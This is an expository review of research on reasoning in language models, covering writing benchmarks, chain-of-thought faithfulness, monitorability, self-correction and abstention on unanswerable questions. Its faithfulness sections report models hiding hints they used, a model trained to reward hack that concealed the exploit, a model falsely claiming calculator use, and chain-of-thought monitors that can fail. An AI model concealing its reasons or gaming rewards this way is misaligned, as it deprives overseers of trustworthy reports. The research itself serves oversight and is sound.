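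METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, however, and METR rates the newest ones "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way in subjects without automatic checks.

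The same contrast appears within software. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents have to find a bug in an interactive program before they can fix it. The best of 15 agents passed 59% of the 200 tasks, and nine passed fewer than half. The agents rarely broke anything that already worked, and nearly all failures came from missing the bug. More time did not guarantee a better result, since the top agent averaged 12 minutes per task and the runner-up, which passed 57.5%, averaged 102.

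Ordinary coding tests also measure only whether the code satisfies the specification, not whether the specification is right, as *SLR-Eval* points out. A brief news item, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), reports that software maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality or departures from the project's conventions. It gives no details of how the maintainers judged the changes. If the figure is right, a large part of what experienced programmers want from code is about as hard to check as prose style.

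### Plans without revisions

Chains of thought help much less with writing. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of models on mathematics and two writing benchmarks, WritingBench and HelloBench.

| Comparison | WritingBench | HelloBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 71.2 → 71.8 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary and thinking versions | 78.2 → 79.1 | 79.8 → 80.4 | 24.6 → 73.9 |
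| DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 | 78.8 → 79.0 | 77.4 → 78.0 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

In relative terms, the writing scores rose by 0.3% to 1.2% and the AIME scores by 99.3% to 221.5%. Only the first row compares a model with itself, while the other two rows compare models with different training, so their differences may not come from thinking alone.

The percentages also exaggerate the contrast, because the AIME scores started so low. But on MATH-500, an easier set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B started at 86.8 and still gained 9.6 points, compared with 0.6 on WritingBench. More seriously, language models graded the writing. Their grades are not directly comparable to a percentage of correct answers, and may miss differences that a reader would notice.

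The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify the steps in the models' chains of thought. On mathematics, the models often checked an answer or backtracked, which helped them get the answer right. On writing, they mostly set themselves subgoals, such as the sections an article should have, and almost never checked or revised a draft.

This pattern fits the argument from checkability. Training on problems with known answers rewards a model for finding errors in its reasoning, but gives it no comparable reward for finding a weak paragraph. The pattern doesn't establish that the missing revisions caused the small gains, so Liu's team trained a model to revise.

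### Teaching a model to revise

In their method, one model writes a draft and a second model judges it against a rubric, a list of criteria that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the task. The first model restates the criticism as its own reasoning, in phrases such as "Wait, I found that...", and revises the draft. The procedure keeps a revision only if the judge's score improves. The team trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 3,000 such examples, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 more tasks.

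During reinforcement learning, a judge compared the finished text with a good reference answer and also rewarded the revisions. It gave each criticism in the chain of thought +1 if the criticism identified a real problem, proposed a change that suited the rubric, and led to that change in the final text, and −1 otherwise. The reward for revising was the average of these scores, so a chain in which three of four criticisms met all the conditions received (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5.

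| Training of Qwen3-8B | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None of the training below | 71.8 |
| Imitating only the final texts | 76.7 |
| Imitating a larger model's ordinary chains of thought | 78.8 |
| Imitating chains of thought with revisions | 80.7 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 82.2 |
| The same, with the reward for good revisions | 83.8 |

The benchmark therefore had plenty of room for improvement, so scores near the ceiling don't fully explain the tiny gain from ordinary thinking. However, more than half of the gain from imitation came from having better texts to copy, and chains with revisions beat a larger model's ordinary chains by only 1.9 points. Rewarding good revisions also made the thinking about 20% shorter than reinforcement learning without that reward did.

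The judge is a limited check. It is a separate model with a written standard, so it can catch problems the writer missed. But its verdict is still a matter of opinion, and two language models may both rate the same bland sentence highly. The team did compare the rubrics with human judgements before using them.

On WritingBench, about 70% of the helpful revisions improved general qualities such as clarity, completeness and depth, while the rest corrected facts or logic or met a requirement the draft had missed. On research reports, where the model could compare its draft with source material, these more checkable revisions made up 59% of the helpful ones.

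### Training with and without thinking

*LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained two copies of the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, to write long texts. One had to plan and reflect before writing, and the other wrote immediately. Both received rewards for suitable length, for following the required format without repetition, and for quality as predicted by a model trained on human preferences. For a 3,000-word essay, for example, any length from 2,700 to 3,300 words earned the full reward for length.

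The copy that planned did worse at first, while it was learning the format, but later overtook the other. On Arena-Write, where a judge compares pairs of texts and the results are converted into chess-style Elo ratings, it finished at 1221 and the other copy at 668. That gap implies that its text would win about 96% of direct comparisons. On WritingBench, which grades each text separately on a ten-point scale, the planning copy scored 8.12 and the other 8.04.

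The two results can't both be good guides to how much thinking helps. Direct comparison is more sensitive to small differences, and a judge that slightly prefers one text may choose it almost every time. But the Arena-Write judge was Qwen2.5-72B, the same model the team used to build its quality reward, so the judge may favor whatever the reward encouraged. Also, 40% of the Arena-Write tasks call for more than 2,000 words, which suits a model that plans.

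WritingBench's detailed scores suggest where the planning helped. The largest difference, 7.4 against 7.0, was in meeting length requirements, which a program can check. The scores for academic and educational writing were the same to one decimal place. In literature and art, the planning model led by 7.8 to 7.6.

As training continued, the model's plans grew longer and then leveled off. Wu and colleagues suggest that once a plan is good enough, drafting whole paragraphs in advance adds little and uses up space. In a separate comparison, readers tended to prefer their final model to two leading open models. But they did not have readers compare writing with and without thinking, and the final model had extra training on books, reports and academic papers.

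### The next chapter of a novel

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) introduces a way to compute a reward for fiction automatically, without having a model judge the writing. The study used 30 recent novels. For each chapter, a small model with 7 billion parameters read an outline of the book, summaries of the story so far, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next chapter. It then reasoned before writing a detailed plan.

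A frozen copy of the model calculated the perplexity of the real next chapter, first without the plan and then with it. Perplexity is lower when a text is more predictable. A plan that lowered it from 20 to 19.6, for example, improved the prediction by 2%, which was enough for the full reward. An improvement of less than 0.05% earned nothing.

This reward relies on a fixed text, so the model can't earn it by flattering a judge. But it measures how well a plan predicts what one author wrote, so a plan for a different and equally good chapter could earn nothing. Gurung and Lapata acknowledge their assumption that better prediction leads to better writing, and they tested it by having people who work in creative writing compare generated chapters.

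| Quality | Preference for trained planning over no planning |
|---|---|
| Overall | 76.5% |
| Creativity | 81.2% |
| Language | 80.0% |
| Plot | 52.9% |
| Development | 52.9% |
| Characters | 46.7% |

Surprisingly, planning improved creativity and language but not plot. Plot may not have improved because the model without a plan also had the synopsis, which already set out what was supposed to happen. The same frozen model wrote both chapters, so a better plan was enough to change how readers felt about the language.

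Each comparison rests on only 20 judgements, though, and the overall figure matches 13 wins out of 17 once ties are left out. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty. Against a model that planned without special training, the trained model had a win rate of 64.7%, which is well within the range of chance. In a smaller version with 3 billion parameters, readers preferred the planner without special training for creativity and language.

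### Structure, coverage and taste

The best-supported benefits of planning are the ones that are easiest to check. A model that plans keeps to the requested length more reliably and may cover more of what it should. On research reports, Qwen3-8B mentioned 63.8% of the key points before Liu's team trained it and 72.5% afterward, compared with 68.9% for a version trained on ordinary chains of thought. Wu and colleagues believe planning also improves the structure of long texts, and it probably does, but their evidence comes mainly from grades given by models.

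Short pieces may not need a plan. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to plan novels and scripts but to write poems and slogans directly. They describe the result as an emergent ability to tell which tasks need planning. That description is hard to accept given how they rewarded the models. A text earned 2 points if a judge preferred it to another and lost 2 if not, and a short text lost 5 more if it included a plan. Assuming both had a suitable length, a planned poem that won therefore scored −3, while an unplanned poem that lost scored −2. The model learned to avoid planning poems because training penalized the plan whether or not it improved the poem.

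Taste means recognizing that a passage is dull or false in tone even though it meets every requirement, and knowing what to write instead. Readers' preferences for creativity and language in Gurung and Lapata's experiment come closest here to showing that reasoning improves taste, but they come from a comparison between two versions of a small model. Early trials also included the chapters the novelists had written. Readers preferred those almost every time, so Gurung and Lapata left them out of later comparisons.

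## Faithfulness: whether the written steps are the real reasons

A chain of thought is faithful if it states what determined the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses a common definition of faithfulness from 2020, the alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process.

Correctness and plausibility are separate from faithfulness and from each other. Steps are correct if they are true and follow from one another, and plausible if a reader finds them convincing. All eight combinations of the three properties can occur, as the invented examples below illustrate. In some examples, the prompt happens to contain an answer key that the model can copy.

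| Correct | Plausible | Faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model writes 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and uses the 3 to get 9. |
| Yes | Yes | No | It writes the same steps but copies the 9 from the key. |
| Yes | No | Yes | It adds 36 and 59 by combining "about 92" with "ends in 5", and writes exactly that. |
| Yes | No | No | It copies the 9 and justifies it with a valid but bizarre detour through square roots. |
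| No | Yes | Yes | It counts the ways to seat eight people around a table, overlooks some of them, and gives the total it reached. |
| No | Yes | No | It copies a wrong answer from the key and writes a convincing argument for it. |
| No | No | Yes | It writes 23 − 20 = 4 and uses the 4 to get 10. |
| No | No | No | It writes 23 − 20 = 4 and 4 + 6 = 9, but copies the 9 from the key. |

A reader can judge from the text whether the written steps are correct and plausible, but faithfulness depends on what happened inside the network. To test it, researchers have to trace the computation, or change something and see whether the answer changes.

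### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built an approximate copy of the network from parts called features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept, and mapped which features influenced which. They then suppressed some of these features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the map predicted.

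To add 36 and 59, the network followed two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used a memorized table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got this, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. That method, which children learn at school, is correct and plausible, but the network didn't use it.

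Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training directly shaped how it adds. Nothing made the explanation match the method, so the model can give a false account without intending to mislead.

This explanation came after the answer and could not have affected it, so the team traced some chains of thought as well. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and it did so by working out the square root of 64, as its text stated. In the others it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. Once, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the team found no sign of any calculation. Another time, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The problem involved multiplying the cosine by 5, so the network divided 4 by 5 and gave a cosine starting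 with 0.8. (If the angle is in radians, the real value is about 0.76.)

When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the cosine steps always changed to reach the new suggestion, while the square root stayed the same. This result is the strongest evidence of the set because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the features.

The examples don't show how common such mismatches are, because the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases come from those successes. Understanding the result for a prompt of only tens of words also takes a few hours of human work, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). A reasoning model's chain can be thousands of words long, so most studies of faithfulness test the model without examining its internal computation.

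### The hint experiments

In a hint experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. This feature affected the final answer but never appeared in the chains of thought.

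Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some hints were correct and others deliberately wrong. The more neutral ones included a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, and fake metadata that listed the answer. The more worrying ones included a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system. This message contained the answer and left the model to decide whether to use it.

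When their answers relied on a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included the unauthorized access message, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity. The models also seemed to mention hints less often on harder questions.

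Anthropic expected that a model would mention hints more often if it learned to rely more on its chain of thought. To test this, the company gave an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet further reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics and coding problems. In relative terms, the rate of mentions at first rose by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then leveled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. This isn't surprising, since a reward for the final answer gives a model no credit for mentioning a hint.

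In the last experiment, the researchers trained the model to reward hack by rewarding it for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The model learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of its chains. On a question about which of four things increases cancer risk, the hint pointed to fish, and the model wrote a long explanation of why fish was correct. The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a flaw in its training without revealing this in its chain of thought, though the figures don't measure how often ordinary models cheat, since the training was designed to produce this behavior.

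How often a model mentions a hint depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The same paper cites a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. A figure such as 25% or 39% therefore describes how a model behaves with a particular set of hints and isn't a general measure of its faithfulness.

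### What a missing hint proves

Leaving a hint out of the written steps isn't proof of deception. If a prompt states that the answer is A, the network can use that in a single forward pass, so using it doesn't require any written steps. Any short account of a large computation also leaves something out.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that many chains of thought that fail the hint test are incomplete rather than unfaithful. They repeated the test on three small open models. As usual, when a model switched to the hinted answer, its chain didn't mention the hint at least 80% of the time. They then replaced the chains that didn't mention the hint with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. So some of these chains had influenced the answer even though they left out the hint.

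The researchers also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. This is weaker support than it seems, because a model that mentioned the hint in only one chain out of ten would still do so at least once in 16 attempts about 81% of the time, and a user normally reads one chain. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares.

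"Incomplete" may well be the fairer word for many of these chains, but a reader still can't learn from them why the model changed its answer, because they leave out the reason.

### When the model needs the text

The limit on serial computation provides a stronger reply to the hint experiments. If a model needs many dependent steps to use an influence, that influence should leave traces in the chain of thought, because the model has to write down the intermediate results.

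METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested this with hints that were harder to use, which it calls clues. One was an email about a brainteaser in which a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and 8 inches remain. The target answer is the original length plus 4, so a model has to work out 11 and then 15 to use the clue. METR paired its 131 clues with mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, and asked for a number instead of a choice of letters, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

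METR tested Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B. It counted a chain as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. In 21,272 runs where the model couldn't use the clue without a chain of thought, only three chains plausibly failed to do either. Under Anthropic's stricter standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even with complex clues. For example, a chain could show all the arithmetic needed to work out the clue but claim that the numbers had come in a dream.

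OpenAI's o3 then read each problem with the model's reasoning and answer, but not the clue, and judged whether the model had used one. It identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that hadn't. It did almost as well with simple clues that the models often didn't mention in their reasoning. So a reader can detect from a chain of thought that something is wrong, even when the chain doesn't include what it is. One weakness is that the models usually ignored the clues, so METR had to write an unnatural prompt to get the models to use them. That prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often.

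METR made the hint itself difficult, so the model had to work on it in writing. In Anthropic's tests, the hints were simple, and a simple hint is no harder to copy when the question is hard. This difference accounts for why METR's results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

Several studies from 2026 measure how much a model's answer depends on its written steps. He, Fan and colleagues proved in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) that when a chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on its content, accuracy can't exceed what a fixed number of forward passes could achieve. They tested this on a variant of the five-card shuffles with 60 possible results instead of 120. Small transformers that wrote out each intermediate result were always right on lists of up to 128 steps. When filler replaced those results, their accuracy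 fell below 2%, about the same as guessing.

The team did the same to four open reasoning models on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, and by 82 points for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME. But shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. So by the end of a chain, the model mostly has to find the sentence that states the answer. The result reached that point through the text, but the experiment doesn't show which earlier sentences contributed to it. The proofs also don't require the text to be faithful or even readable.

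Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, ended with a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The kind of error differed between benchmarks, but that explains little of the gap, because when the researchers altered numbers in a harder arithmetic task, 64.5% of the errors carried through to the answer.

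Jia and Mu call the chain of thought decorative where the model ignores planted errors. That is too strong for GSM8K, where written steps greatly improve scores. The question was still in the prompt, so the model could have recalculated the altered step, which would be good reasoning. The experiment measures whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the computation behind it. In a model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, fewer planted errors carried through to the answer and the difference between tasks was smaller.

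In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the text of a chain of thought with the network's internal state. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads values inside the network, to predict the final answer partway through the chain. Another language model read only the text so far and had to identify the answer it indicated, if any. On MMLU, the probe could predict R1's answer well before it was clear from the text. On the harder questions of GPQA, the probe and the text reader improved at almost the same rate, with an average difference of 0.012, compared with 0.417 on MMLU. For gpt-oss the contrast was smaller, with differences of 0.227 on GPQA and 0.435 on MMLU.

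On easy questions, much of the text comes after the answer is largely settled. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. But backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost exclusively in answers where the probe's prediction also shifted substantially, so a "wait" in the text often accompanies real uncertainty inside the network.

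### Needed but still misleading

A model can need its chain of thought and still leave out what decided the answer. Suppose a cafeteria manager asks which of two apple suppliers will be cheaper over five years, and mentions liking one of them. The model may need to write out the arithmetic, and every sum may be correct, but the manager's preference could still affect which costs the model includes. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) confirms that an influence can go undetected in such cases.

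A chain of thought can be clear and complete without giving the model's real reasons. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate chains of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models scored high on both measures when tested on difficult benchmarks. But a chain written to justify an answer hinted at in the prompt can also be easy to follow and contain every step of an argument for that answer.

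The serial argument also applies only as long as models can't do much more computation between tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) provides a way to calculate an upper limit on the serial computation a network can do without writing it down. Recurrent depth would raise that limit. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less informative to observers than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

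### What a reader learns from sensible steps

A reader who finds the steps sensible knows that a sensible argument for the answer exists, but not that this argument produced the answer. The reader also can't easily tell which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how individual steps affected the answer and found that the text indicated the important ones reasonably well when the answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right.

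Whether the written steps are the model's real reasons may not matter in mathematics, because a valid proof is valid however the model found it. It matters much more when the steps support an answer without proving it, as in a diagnosis or a moral recommendation. Researchers still often treat the steps as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that build chain of thought into a model or dataset also present it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

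If a doctor mentions a suspected diagnosis to a model and it responds with a well-argued case for that diagnosis, the doctor can't tell from the argument whether the symptoms or the suggestion led to the answer. Asking again without the suggestion, or with a different one, would be a better test than reading the argument more closely.

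## Rationality: knowing when a step is wrong or a question has no answer

A chain of thought can accurately describe how a model reached its answer and still be bad reasoning. Suppose someone asks how far a train has gone in three hours but doesn't give its speed. A model might write that trains often average 80 km/h and that 3 × 80 = 240, then answer 240 km. The multiplication is correct, and the text may well describe what the network did, but the question can't be answered without the train's speed.

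### Three senses of a rational step

People call a step rational for at least three reasons. It may follow from what came before (the logical sense). The evidence may support it, with the model as confident as that evidence warrants (the evidential sense). Or it may be worth the time, tokens or risk involved (the practical sense).

The answer of 240 km follows from the assumed speed, but nothing in the question supports that speed, so the answer fails in the evidential sense. If the model had written "240 km, if the train averaged 80 km/h", the same calculation would have been fine.

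A step can also fit the evidence without following from the steps before it. Suppose the passenger has an express ticket and every express stops at York. If a model generates "this train stops at York, so it must be an express", the conclusion is probably right because of the ticket, but the argument is invalid because slow trains may stop at York too.

Suppose the model detects that the speed is missing, then rereads the question forty times before reporting it. Each rereading may be accurate, but those after the first one or two waste tokens.

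### Asking a model to check its work

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could improve their answers by reviewing them, as many researchers hoped at the time. The models answered a question, criticized their answer and then answered again, without being told whether the first answer was right.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
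|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its first drop on GSM8K amounts to eight questions. GPT-3.5's drop on common-sense questions is too large to be due to chance. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, and that asking the model to review its answer may push it toward another option.

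Reviewing answers is also hard because a model can spoil correct answers while fixing wrong ones. A model that is right 95% of the time gains 2.5 percentage points by fixing half of its errors, but loses nearly 3 points if it also spoils 3% of its correct answers. GPT-3.5 could often find a better answer on another try, but it couldn't tell which answers needed another try. When researchers used the known solutions to stop the process at a correct answer, its score on GSM8K rose to 84.3%.

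Having several copies of the model criticize one another didn't solve this. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses, scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

### Errors planted in the model's text

Reasoning models do much better than this, at least when someone else has put the error there. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then counted how often the model still reached the right answer. The gap between the two is what Tsui calls the blind spot:

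blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it recovers from errors when they are in its own text instead of a user's message. If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own text, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models could recognize the mistakes, since they corrected them when a user made them. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some recovered slightly more often from errors in their own text than from errors in a user's message.

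When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot of the ordinary models shrank by 89.3% on average, which made up most of the difference. The Qwen3 models can run with thinking off or on, which allows a direct comparison. The figures show how often each model reached the right answer after an error in its own text.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking off, with "Wait" added | Thinking on |
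|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In common datasets for ordinary fine-tuning, the typical example contains no words like "Wait" or "However" that signal a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, very few of them about mathematics, reduced its blind spot on mathematical errors by 76.0%. Much of the benefit of thinking mode on this test therefore seems to come from a habit of rechecking earlier work.

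A model can give the right answer without correcting an error in its written reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the chains of thought of four open reasoning models. Three of these had learned to reason from R1's output. On GSM8K, those three corrected the error in writing less than 6% of the time, but in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right answer after a chain that was still wrong. In one example, the chain concluded $20, but the model answered $18. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected the error in writing more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on the harder MATH-500.

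The models might have memorized the answers, so Phan and colleagues tested them on new, unpublished problems. The models might also have ignored the chain and solved the problem again, so another test hid the question and left them only the faulty chain to work from. Some silent recovery remained in both tests. The researchers also found a consistent difference in the network's internal state between recovered answers and ordinary ones. Adding that difference to the internal state made the models better at spotting mistakes.

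Models recover much less well when the planted text is a whole line of thought. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that had also learned from R1. When asked whether a passage about, say, photosynthesis addressed a given mathematics problem, the larger models were almost always right. But when the researchers put the same kind of passage at the start of the models' own chain of thought, accuracy on the problems fell sharply, in the worst case by 92% of its original value.

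Larger models weren't more robust. With only the first tenth of an irrelevant passage planted, the smallest model scored about 1.3 times as high as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures and found that in 28 it had continued with the irrelevant topic. In 29 of the 30 it had paused at least once to reconsider, but it only checked details within the wrong problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most with chains that were wrong from start to finish, but accuracy on those still reached at most about half its normal level.

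"Wait" helped far more in Tsui's experiment, probably because most of the errors there were isolated slips. A model can fix a wrong sum by redoing it, but if it has been solving the wrong problem, it has to go back to the question. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. In wrong chains, the network's early layers drew mostly on the step the model had just written and very little on the question.

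A model is unlikely to begin a mathematics problem by writing about photosynthesis, so these results are better evidence of how models recover from mistakes than of how often they make them. The results also come from open models, because outsiders generally can't insert text into the chains of thought of the leading commercial ones.

### Errors the model makes itself

A model has a good chance of detecting an error deliberately inserted into a chain of reasoning, because it is usually one the model would not have made. Its own mistakes are harder to detect, because whatever caused them is still present when it checks.

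Phan and colleagues found that when their models reasoned normally on GSM8K and reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer corrected it only about 5% to 11% of the time, depending on the model. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They therefore had the knowledge to fix at least that share of these errors, but it is far below what the 64.5% blind spot for planted errors might suggest.

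Newer models still build on their own false premises. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), three open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-27B, attempted the 2026 AIME problems while a panel of other models looked for faults in their reasoning. For one of the three, the paper counts 8,711 faulty steps among about 295,000 (3%), of which the panel judged 3,681 fatal. The most common failure of self-monitoring was a long stretch of reasoning from a false premise that the model never corrected, and it was almost always fatal. In a smaller training experiment, *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) also found that early errors usually carried through to the end.

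Repeated sampling doesn't always reveal such errors. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) measured how widely a model's probabilities were spread over possible next tokens as it reasoned. In some combinations of model and test, uncertainty kept building, and the whole chain best predicted whether the answer would be wrong. In others, the opening of the chain predicted failure better than the whole chain, which suggests that the model had settled on a wrong approach early. Their predictions about these two patterns held in 20 of 23 combinations.

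A model that settles early may give the same wrong answer every time, and self-consistency then makes the mistake look like a confident result.

A model's stated confidence is not much help in spotting errors either. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) asked for confidence ratings from 1 to 5, which averaged 4.87 for correct chains and 4.55 for wrong ones. A probe that read the internal state of Qwen2.5-3B did far better. Given one correct and one wrong chain, it identified the correct one about 95% of the time.

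Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors internally while expressing confidence in them. The evidence is weaker than the 95% suggests, because a probe can score well just by recognizing hard problems. When the team compared correct and wrong chains for the same problem, the probe's scores differed much less, equivalent to telling the chains apart about 65% of the time. The one reasoning model they tested showed no clear difference. Qwen2.5-3B reached 62% accuracy when the probe picked the best of 12 answers, compared with 75% for a majority vote. So the network contains some information about likely failure, but it is hard to call this knowledge of a particular mistake.

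Checks from outside the model work better, as they do in coding. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) describes a logic program that finds and repairs faulty steps a model has left in its finished chain. On long chains of relations, these repairs raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 59.91% to 75.09% and Claude Sonnet's from 56.92% to 71.38%. About three quarters of the errors the program detected in these two models' chains were simple mistakes about the direction of a relation, such as reading "Anna is Ben's mother" the wrong way round. The models almost never invented a premise.

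Developers may also be able to train models to recover from their own mistakes by having them continue from the opening steps of failed chains, as *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) proposes.

### Questions with a missing premise

The train question tests whether a model can recognize that information is missing, rather than whether it can find a wrong step. The best response is abstention, which means declining to answer and, ideally, explaining what is missing.

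In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) made 582 unanswerable questions by removing one necessary number from GSM8K problems. They counted a response as an abstention only if the model identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

| Model | Abstained | Tokens, number missing | Tokens, original question |
|---|---|---|---|
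| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44.0% | 219 | 246 |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's reasoning | 24.6% | 2,302 | 519 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |

The first two models in the table are ordinary models and the rest are reasoning models. Most of the reasoning models abstained less often and wrote several times as much, but o1 abstained more than any other model, so training a model to reason does not inevitably lead to low abstention. Abstention also depended on the kind of gap in the question, though not simply on how obvious the gap was. When Fan and colleagues followed a story about cookies with a question about pencils, R1 abstained 84.3% of the time and o1 99.0%. When they asked for the value of formulas such as ln(a + b) without defining the variables, R1 abstained only 6.0% of the time and o1 78.0%.

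In 95.5% of its chains on the questions with a missing number, R1 wrote that the problem might not be solvable, on average by the second step, but it still gave an answer in most cases. Asked for the value of *a*, with no other information, it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models' internal states differ between solvable and unsolvable problems even when the models don't abstain.

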